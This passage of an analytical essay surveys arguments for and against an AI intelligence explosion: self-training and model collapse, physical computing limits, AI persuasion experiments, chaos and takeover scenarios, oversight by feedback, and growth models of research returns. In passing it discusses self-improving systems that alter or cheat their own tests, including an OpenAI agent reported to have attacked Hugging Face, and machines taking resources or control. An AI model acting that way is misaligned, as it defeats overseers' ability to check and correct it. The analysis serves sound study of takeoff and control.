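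This limit doesn't by itself rule out self-improvement, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure ability. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but in practice it would never finish. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess, and after hours of games against itself it beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. The rules already determined which moves were good, and AlphaZero used computation to turn that information into a form it could use.

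Zenil measures this with a simple example. A prize is in one of n boxes, and a learner has time to open b of them. What the learner finds out on average, in bits, is

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

Suppose a prize is hidden at random in one of 1,024 boxes, and opening a box represents a step of computation. The prize's location amounts to 10 bits of information. A learner who opens no boxes knows 0 of those bits, and one who opens half the boxes knows 5.5 on average, so more computation yields more knowledge even though the contents of the boxes stay the same. An AI with no access to new data does face a limit, because it cannot learn the result of an experiment that its existing data don't settle. But computation alone could take it a long way toward that limit, and an AI with a laboratory or an internet connection can also gather new data.

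Some tasks also have a best possible result. Yampolskiy's example is checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play leads to a draw, and no amount of intelligence will ever improve on that. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence has a similar maximum. It scores an agent in every computable environment and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

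V(π, μ) measures how well agent π achieves its goals in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's overall score is the weighted sum of these values across environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. The weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest score.

Hutter's 2012 article "Can Intelligence Explode?" distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and considers possible upper bounds on intelligence. The Legg–Hutter scale has a maximum, but a bounded measure can still show large improvements, as when a class's average exam mark rises from 40% to 99%. Nobody can calculate how far people fall short of AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, because the formula for the score includes Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no program can compute in general.

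### Models trained on their own output

Language models can produce unlimited text, so a model could in theory improve by training on what it writes. In the first version of his paper, from January 2026, Zenil claimed to prove that this must fail because the model inevitably degenerates as the share of outside data in training falls toward zero. He has since called the earlier formulations too strong and revised the paper to make a narrower, more convincing argument.

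A language model is in effect a probability distribution Q over texts. Suppose that its successor R trains only on text that Q writes. The average loss that training tries to reduce is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) depends only on the old model. D(Q‖R) measures how much the new model differs from the old one, and is zero only when they are the same. Their sum, the training loss, is therefore lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one. Training a model on its own output, with nothing else involved, does not tend to improve it.

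In practice R receives only a finite sample of N texts, which can make the problem worse. In a simplified model with finitely many possible outputs, each generation copies the frequencies in a random sample from the one before. Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ, and each generation multiplies this chance by 1 − 1/N on average. With N = 1,000, about 37% of the diversity remains after 1,000 generations. Rare outputs that are absent from one sample never return, much as rare genes disappear from a small population. Real models have also lost diversity in experiments, with unusual outputs disappearing first.

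With billions of examples per generation, the loss in this simple model would be tiny. Fresh outside data can also prevent it, and surprisingly little is enough. Suppose that generation t mixes in a share αₜ of outside data, and ignore sampling errors. The initial error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − αₜ each time. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error that remains after t generations is

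1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

The remaining error goes to zero, even though the share of outside data does too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away. Whether the error disappears depends on the total influence of the outside data over time. In the first version of the paper, a vanishing share was assumed to be enough to cause collapse, which the first example refutes.

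Outside checking changes the process more fundamentally than outside data. Suppose that a model writes 100 attempted proofs for each of many theorems, that 2 in every 100 are correct, and that a proof checker throws out the rest. The successor then trains on the distribution

Q′(x) = w(x)Q(x)/Z

where w(x) is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for any other, and Z is the share that passes, here 0.02. The model has written every word of the training data, but the best successor is now better than the old model and not a copy of it. Zenil gives other examples of such outside checks, including the rules of Go, the running time of a program and the result of an experiment. None of them requires new text from people.

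The assumption behind Zenil's result therefore fails, as he accepts, whenever companies train models on code that has to pass tests or on problems whose answers a program can check. His paper's title says the Singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which roughly means that a system builds explicit models of how things work and tests them. But he allows that an ordinary neural network could learn to do this internally. He rejects only the idea that a model retraining on its own output is already on the way to an intelligence explosion.

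Zenil's harder question is how a self-improving system can check its own progress. The rules of Go, which decide who wins, never change, but a system that improves at everything must also get better at judging what counts as an improvement. If it can alter its own tests, it may make them easier to pass. It can also cheat on tests it can't alter, as an OpenAI agent was trying to do when it attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Using a second model as the judge may not help much if both make the same mistakes. Zenil tested language models on predicting sequences of digits and found that their departures from an ideal predictor were more similar within a model family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). He treats this finding as exploratory.

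Zenil's result implies that a model that only imitates itself can at best stay as it is. If a model has an outside check, how far it can improve depends on how much the check covers. Such checks cover proofs and programs well, but long-term plans and scientific judgment are much harder to check.

### Physical limits

Physics limits all computers, whatever their software. Yampolskiy cites limits worked out by Hans Bremermann, Jacob Bekenstein and Seth Lloyd, among others. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second. The limit comes from quantum mechanics, in which a system's energy determines how fast it can change state. To reach this limit, a computer would have to convert its entire mass into energy, and it would be as hot as a nuclear explosion.

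Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The two kinds of operation are not quite comparable, but the gap is a factor of roughly 5 × 10³⁵, or 119 doublings. At one doubling every two years, closing it would take nearly 240 years.

A more practical limit comes from heat. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 chip uses 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times as much. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses over 200,000 times the minimum. This physical limit leaves room for large gains in efficiency, but engineers may never get close to it, and shortages of electricity or chips could stop progress much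 sooner.

These limits rule out infinite growth, as Chalmers accepts, but they allow an intelligence explosion that goes very far before levelling off. Walsh grants that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit, but sees little reason to think the limit is far beyond us. This is a fair point about intelligence, because nobody knows how much ability a given amount of computing can produce, but the physical limits on computing itself are much clearer.

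A task can be permanently infeasible if the computation it requires grows exponentially, because physics limits how much any computer can do. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could try a key with every operation, it would still need about 7 billion billion years to try them all. So not even a superintelligence could break the cipher this way, though it might find a flaw in the design or persuade someone to reveal the key. AI research doesn't seem to be this kind of task, since human researchers make progress with brains that run on about 20 watts.

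## Whether a takeoff needs human-like intelligence, and what limits on prediction mean for control

A machine might be able to improve AI without having a mind like a human researcher's. If so, an intelligence explosion could start without AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI would not rule it out. They try to rule it out with a second argument in the opening chapter of their book.

- D1. A Singularity would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
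- D2. At least in the early stages, this AI would need people's help to achieve a series of highly complex goals, and so would have to communicate with them persuasively.
- D3. Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
- D4. Therefore a Singularity would require an AGI.
- E. Since AGI is impossible (C), the Singularity is impossible.

Anyone who rejects C can reject E straight away. But D1, D2 and D3 are open to doubt even if AGI is impossible.

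D1 assumes a single AI that engineers its own successor. Companies build modern language models, which no single person could build, by dividing the work among many people and programs. A large collection of specialised programs might likewise produce a better AI, even if none of them could do it alone.

An AI can need people's help without having to persuade them, contrary to D2. Thousands of engineers already work on better AI, and investors pay for the chips and electricity, without any AI having persuaded them to. Persuasion would matter more once people wanted to stop, but even then a machine might take what it needed without asking, as in the attack on Hugging Face. D2 is more plausible over a longer period, because someone has to build the data centres and power stations, and people who saw that they were losing control would presumably stop cooperating.

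### Research without general intelligence

Programs already write a great deal of software, which a crow can't do, though they lack a crow's general intelligence and may never match it. D3 depends on which abilities AI research requires, and much of that research consists of changing a program, running it and comparing the scores.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguished short-term from long-term goals in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). A short-term goal yields a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to raise a country's income over a generation. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering and at least some parts of scientific discovery, because engineers can train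 a system on work they can grade. They also think AI may well help to improve AI.

One commenter objected that science has long-term goals too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, and until then it was far from obvious that the outline would work. AI research probably includes similar decisions, such as which approach deserves five years of effort, and systems without general intelligence might make them badly.

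People could go on making those decisions while machines did the rest. If machines took over 95% of the work and did it instantly, the remaining 5% would take people as long as before, so research could go at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change and would not require an AGI, but it would not be a Singularity in the full sense, because the process would stop whenever the people did. D3 is therefore much more plausible for the last few percent of the work than for the rest. People can measure how large the human share is and whether it is shrinking.

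### Contests of persuasion

D2 and D3 together imply that a machine without general intelligence could not persuade people well enough. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested part of this claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from world championships.

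The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly rather than from understanding people more deeply. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This counts against D3, because it suggests that a system can beat people at persuasion by means quite unlike theirs. Landgrebe and Smith could say that the systems understood nothing, but they still persuaded people to donate.

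However, the result covers only text conversations, while D2 concerns a series of highly complex goals. Most people approve of giving money to a children's charity, so persuading a stranger to do it would be much easier than persuading a company's directors to give up control of their data centres. The directors would have a lot to lose, time to think and colleagues to consult. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation, noting how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The experiments show that they underestimated AI at one kind of persuasion, but they don't show that an AI could persuade anyone to do whatever it asked.

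### Ruling without general intelligence

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024) endorses Landgrebe and Smith's arguments that AGI is impossible but rejects their reassuring conclusion. He asks whether ruling requires general intelligence, and remarks that the politicians of the past decade give reason to doubt that it does.

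Fjelland does not mean "rule" literally. He worries that many leading figures in Silicon Valley regard the course of technology as inevitable, and people who believe this have little reason to try to change it. He also worries about what he calls the degeneration effect, the loss of skills that people no longer practise. His example, taken from the writer Nicholas Carr, is an airliner that was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot in 2009 when a warning signalled that it was losing lift. The autopilot switched itself off and the captain took over, but he pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward. The plane crashed into a house, and everyone on board died.

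A single crash is weak evidence, especially since commercial flying has become far safer as automation has spread. Landgrebe and Smith could also accept everything Fjelland says and keep their conclusion E, because depending on machines is not the same as an intelligence explosion. But their definition of the Singularity includes irreversibility, and even without AGI, dependence could make AI development hard to reverse. Fjelland wants them only to change the book's title and drop its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and its last page, which treats finding new work for people as the main challenge ahead.

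Rapaport objects that a machine might miss a pun, or respond badly to an emergency, and still "rule the world". Such a machine could fail Landgrebe and Smith's standard for AGI yet be good enough at other tasks to gain power.

### What no intelligence can foresee

A separate argument concerns what a superintelligence could do if one did arrive. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a mind with as much computing power and memory as anyone likes, limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that chaos would still set a low upper limit on some of its abilities, because it could not measure the present exactly.

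AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two researchers, compares how much superintelligence would help in three games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly as children, so a superintelligence could do no better. It could play chess much better than people do. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times first.

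Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round bumpers. After n bounces an initial error e₀ has become

eₙ = 5ⁿ × e₀

Since 5¹² is about 240 million, in 12 bounces an error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, about the size of a bumper.

AI Impacts uses this to reject a kind of story about superintelligence. In the story, an AI confined to a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a chain, because chaos would make some link in it unpredictable.

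The same reasoning might limit an AI's ability to manipulate people. An AI could try to simulate a particular person, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. But AI Impacts reports that when networks of neurons behave chaotically, small errors typically grow large in less than a second. Even the most accurate simulation would therefore soon stop matching whatever activity in the person's brain is chaotic.

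The persuasion experiments suggest that this protects people less than one might hope. A fundraiser only needs to know what makes people in general more likely to give, not what one donor's neurons will do, and average responses can be predictable even when individual ones are not. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, and says only that there may be a fairly low limit on how far people can be manipulated. It also admits that few of the systems people care about are known to be chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or work around it.

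### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman apply a similar idea to business and politics. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little advantage over a human. They argue that the further ahead anyone plans, the less extra intelligence improves the forecast. If they are right, people using short-term AI systems could compete successfully with an AI that pursued long-term goals.

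As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, where the average is about 5. Doctors scored 7.4 and economists 7, but members of parliament scored 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They infer that long-term decisions demand less of the ability these tests measure. But AI Impacts points out that leaders may also need charm, and that few people excel at everything. Chief executives' scores are also evidence against the inference, since they rise from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, where decisions presumably affect more people for longer. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

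Barak and Edelman have a better argument about training. Suppose a system receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is 0.99ᴴ, which is about 37% for 100 steps but only about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A system that rarely succeeds gets very little signal to learn from. This makes it hard to train an AI directly on plans that take years, although skills it learned on shorter tasks might carry over.

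In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming rivals to people. They think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Tournaments that put the same questions to people and machines can test the first prediction. The donation experiment is only weak evidence about the second, because a small gift to charity costs the donor little.

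Chess gives some reason to doubt that people with AI will always keep up with AI alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that there seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since programs improved sharply after AlphaZero. They presume that the human players had become unnecessary. Chess has fixed rules and a short horizon, so the same need not happen in politics. But AI Impacts also thinks people with narrow AI would probably lose to a superintelligence. It argues that chaos may narrow the gap in skill, but that nothing shows the gap is close to zero.

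### Advantage without foresight

The post *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos ruled out planning by a superintelligence, it would also rule out planning by people, who make plans that work in the same chaotic world. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which seems unlikely while science is still making progress. Kaj Sotala similarly concluded from research on human expertise that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve on people substantially.

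Gaining an advantage over rivals also doesn't require foresight. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel. On a wheel with one zero, a bet on red wins 18 times in 37, so the casino keeps on average 1/37 of each stake. After 10,000 equal bets, it has a more than 99% chance of being ahead. Similarly, an AI that repeatedly made slightly better decisions than its competitors could build up a large lead.

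A capable planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, as one reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied on the forum LessWrong. Or it can correct errors as they arise. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's position after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The error would stay within half a millimetre, even after a thousand bounces. Pinball players can't do this, but drivers do something like it when they steer along a winding road without predicting every movement of the wheel.

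A machine that relies on feedback has more trouble keeping a plan secret, because it has to act repeatedly and observe the results, which gives people more chances to notice and respond. Chaos is therefore a strong argument against a takeover that begins with one perfectly chosen sentence, but a much weaker argument against a takeover through a long contest in which the machine reacts faster than its opponents.

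### Predicting and governing AI

If nobody can adequately model a complex system, the people who have to govern AI can't adequately model a society that has just adopted a powerful new technology. Landgrebe and Smith quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries less about robot overlords than about unexpected interactions between people and software that isn't smart enough to avoid damaging complex institutions. This danger doesn't depend on AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith's arguments make it harder to rule out.

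The same difficulty affects their own forecast. AI research looks like a complex system by their criteria, because its participants, methods and goals keep changing. A proof that AGI is impossible would settle the matter without any need to predict what researchers will do. But if the argument supports only a forecast that nobody will find the necessary models, that forecast is a long-range prediction about a complex system, the kind they tell us to distrust.

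AI systems are also hard to predict, even for the people who build them. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is harmful, for much the same reason that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt.

People can still predict some things. We can be fairly sure that a strong chess program will beat us, even though we can't foresee its moves. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the laws of physics would constrain a superintelligence as they constrain us. Even a machine whose plans nobody understood would need energy and computers, which people can track.

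Overseers can use feedback too, by releasing a system to a few users first, watching what it does and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI systems to monitor other AIs and to protect computers against hacking. But feedback works only if people notice a problem while they can still undo it. If a fault doubles in size every day, a daily inspection can catch it by the time it has doubled, while a weekly one may find it 128 times as large. Some mistakes are permanent, so people need to predict them accurately beforehand.

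Overseers also have to keep paying attention, and Fjelland's worry about lost skills matters most here. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the antenna of its satellite navigation system failed. The system kept displaying positions, but they were wrong, and the ship drifted off course for about thirty hours. The officer on duty did not see an important buoy that the ship should have been passing, but he trusted the equipment and did not report that he had missed it. The ship ran aground on a sandbank.

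## Takeoff as a question about returns to research

The time overseers have to catch a mistake depends on how fast AI is improving, and no known law fixes that pace. Many economists and AI researchers therefore treat a takeoff as possible, with a likelihood that depends on measurable quantities. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI adds to the research effort but also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. Progress speeds up if the extra effort more than makes up for the scarcer ideas, and slows down if it doesn't.

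*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. It concludes that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, but calls the evidence preliminary.

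### The growth model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and let E stand for research input, such as the number of researchers. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress in 1995 that AI researchers now apply to software:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

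g = E^λ / A^β

With β = 1, the same team improves software at half the percentage rate once the software is twice as good.

While people do the research, research input E depends on hiring. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of software, A, settles at λ/β times that of E, the rate at which E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. Each time cumulative research input doubles, software doubles r times.

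Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can support. So E = kA for some constant k, and

g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it continues at the same rate.

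With β set to 1 for simplicity, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. That is 0.87 times as long if r is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take the following times.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
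| 20th doubling | 0.9 months | 12 months | 167 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

At r = 1.2, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … ≈ 7.7

The equation therefore gives infinitely good software after about 7.7 times the first doubling time. At r = 0.8 the software never becomes infinitely good, but ten doublings still make it about a thousand times better within twenty years. In this model, an r slightly below 1 rules out acceleration but does not stop progress.

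### Why the infinity is not a forecast

The equation diverges because nothing in it stops the doublings from getting shorter. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of one year, the hundredth takes about 35 seconds. A large training run can currently take three months or more, so the equation would stop describing anything engineers could do long before the hundredth doubling. The value of r must also eventually drop below 1, as software approaches computational and physical limits.

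In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an equation of this type to about two thousand years of world population estimates. The fit was very good, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow in the late 1960s, so the world now has only a little over 8 billion people. Thorstad uses this case to warn against projecting accelerating growth far into the future.

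Ord (2026) raises a more mathematical objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't drop below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so AI cannot become infinitely capable by any date, however much each generation adds.

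Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while generations were getting shorter, become a fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off near some ceiling. The change could still be enormous. If the shortest possible generation took a month and each generation doubled the quality of the software, the software would improve 4,096-fold in a year.

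Some measures can reach infinity harmlessly. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task. This would be impressive, but the system might be no better at anything else.

### How fast ideas run out

Most sceptics who accept that a takeoff is possible doubt that AI would keep improving fast enough to sustain one. Thorstad is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he thinks defenders of the singularity hypothesis need strong evidence because they predict such extreme growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for example, AI's intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but it reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, when the equation diverges.

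One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that ideas usually get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by a factor of 18. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because the industry put much more labour and capital into research.

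The semiconductor figures give a rough value for r. Research input must have grown about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. Progress could therefore have accelerated despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity if better chips had supplied research input in proportion. Chips did not do this, and the input included expensive equipment as well as researchers, so the figure does not carry over to AI software. But it shows that a takeoff is possible even when research productivity is falling. The model already includes that fall through β, and a takeoff depends on whether research input grows fast enough to compensate.

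Thorstad can reply that r has to stay high through many doublings, and that even a small decline in productivity each cycle adds up. This is a good reason to doubt a very large explosion, but it is less relevant to whether AI progress would speed up tenfold for a few years.

In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". As Walsh reports, they argued that understanding natural systems more deeply requires ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories, and that this slows progress towards understanding cognition. In the model, the brake corresponds to a high β. Since 2011, however, AI has advanced mainly by training larger networks, without waiting for a theory of human cognition. The brake may still affect machine-learning research, but we can't infer from neuroscience how strongly.

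Walsh gives a simple example of how self-improvement could continue forever but add little intelligence. Suppose a system's intelligence starts at 1, its first improvement adds 1/2, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. The total approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

Yampolskiy answers that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as in the series

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … = ∞

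He is right about the mathematics, but this series grows extremely slowly and takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. If each generation took a year, a system improving this way would need over 12,000 years to become ten times as intelligent. But if the first generation took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years, and the system would pass every level of intelligence within that time. In Ord's analysis, infinite growth by a finite date requires both that the improvements add up without limit and that the generation times add up to a finite total. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy offers data on how large successive improvements to AI would be.

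### Whether better AI is better at improving AI

Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 generations produce a system more than ten times as intelligent. In the model's terms, the thesis roughly means that r stays at or above 1 as intelligence increases.

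Chalmers expects that the gains might even get larger. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad makes two convincing objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about later progress. Also, many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

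Walsh also distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at learning tasks. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve their own learning algorithms, which people had to do slowly. People likewise find it easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general, and average performance on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

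Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. He replies that a system superior to people at everything would also be superior at AI research. That is true by definition, but it doesn't tell us how much faster the research would go. Walsh's observation about learning algorithms is now dated. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system built on a language model, found improvements that shortened the training of language models by 1%. That is very far from an explosion, but it does improve the process that produces such systems.

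Two of Walsh's other arguments have less force against the growth model. He says that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and he quotes Steven Pinker's remark that "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Yampolskiy suggests that a dog might learn chess given thousands of years, but concedes that this is speculation. The growth model only applies when AI can already do the research, and at that point more speed does help. Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold beyond which AI would take off. The model needs no such threshold, because it depends on how much of the research AI can do.

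François Chollet made a different argument in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He holds that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. In his view, most human problem-solving ability is in our civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, so a single brilliant machine would achieve little alone. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine genius working in isolation, but a weaker one against an AI company, which gives its systems the scientific literature, thousands of computers and many copies of themselves to work with.

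Chollet also observes that science is already a self-improving system. Discoveries give scientists better instruments and computers, yet progress seems roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. But the feedback in science has always depended on people. A discovery that doubles what a laboratory can do doesn't double the number of scientists, whereas an algorithm that halves the cost of running an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many. Chollet's example is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if discoveries also increased the number of researchers.

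Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, as measured by Elo rating. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody has a scale of general intelligence that would settle which description is right. The growth model avoids this problem by counting researchers, but a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one outstanding researcher would.

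### Published estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in software quality with past growth in research input. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that they found r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, the field with the most available data. This estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a typical value of about 1.25 from the same study, which also covers fields such as computer vision. The DeepMind paper describes the evidence as inconclusive.

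In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research for Epoch AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. Also in 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, modelled a software explosion using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

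To calculate how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the starting rate would take about five weeks.

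The value of λ in this calculation is suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. This affects the result because, although r determines whether progress accelerates, λ − β determines how quickly. If we keep r the same and lower λ to 0.7, the tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17.

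Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a broader measure of research input that includes computing for experiments. They assume that this input has roughly tripled each year. If algorithms have also become three times as efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, the return to research is

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

But they list other estimates of algorithmic progress. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models would lower the return to 0.83, and an estimate of tenfold a year, which includes all stages of development, would raise it to 2.1. Whether the return is above or below 1 therefore depends on which estimate is used for this single input.

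Published values of r may be too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing but only small ones with little. With a fixed stock of computers, r might be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research input by counting people who have published papers in a field, which could bias the result in either direction.

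The value of r also doesn't reflect the size of the initial jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million such researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Suppose that research input rises a thousandfold, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, so that r is 0.8. In the model, progress immediately becomes about 250 times as fast. It then slows with every doubling, but takes forty doublings to return to its old pace. If this were realistic, AI could take off even with r below 1. The obvious objection is that all these AI researchers would have to share the same computers.

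### Whether computing holds research back

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. More researchers can partly make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu combine research computing K and labour L into a single research effort F. If both have equal weight, their formula is

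F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

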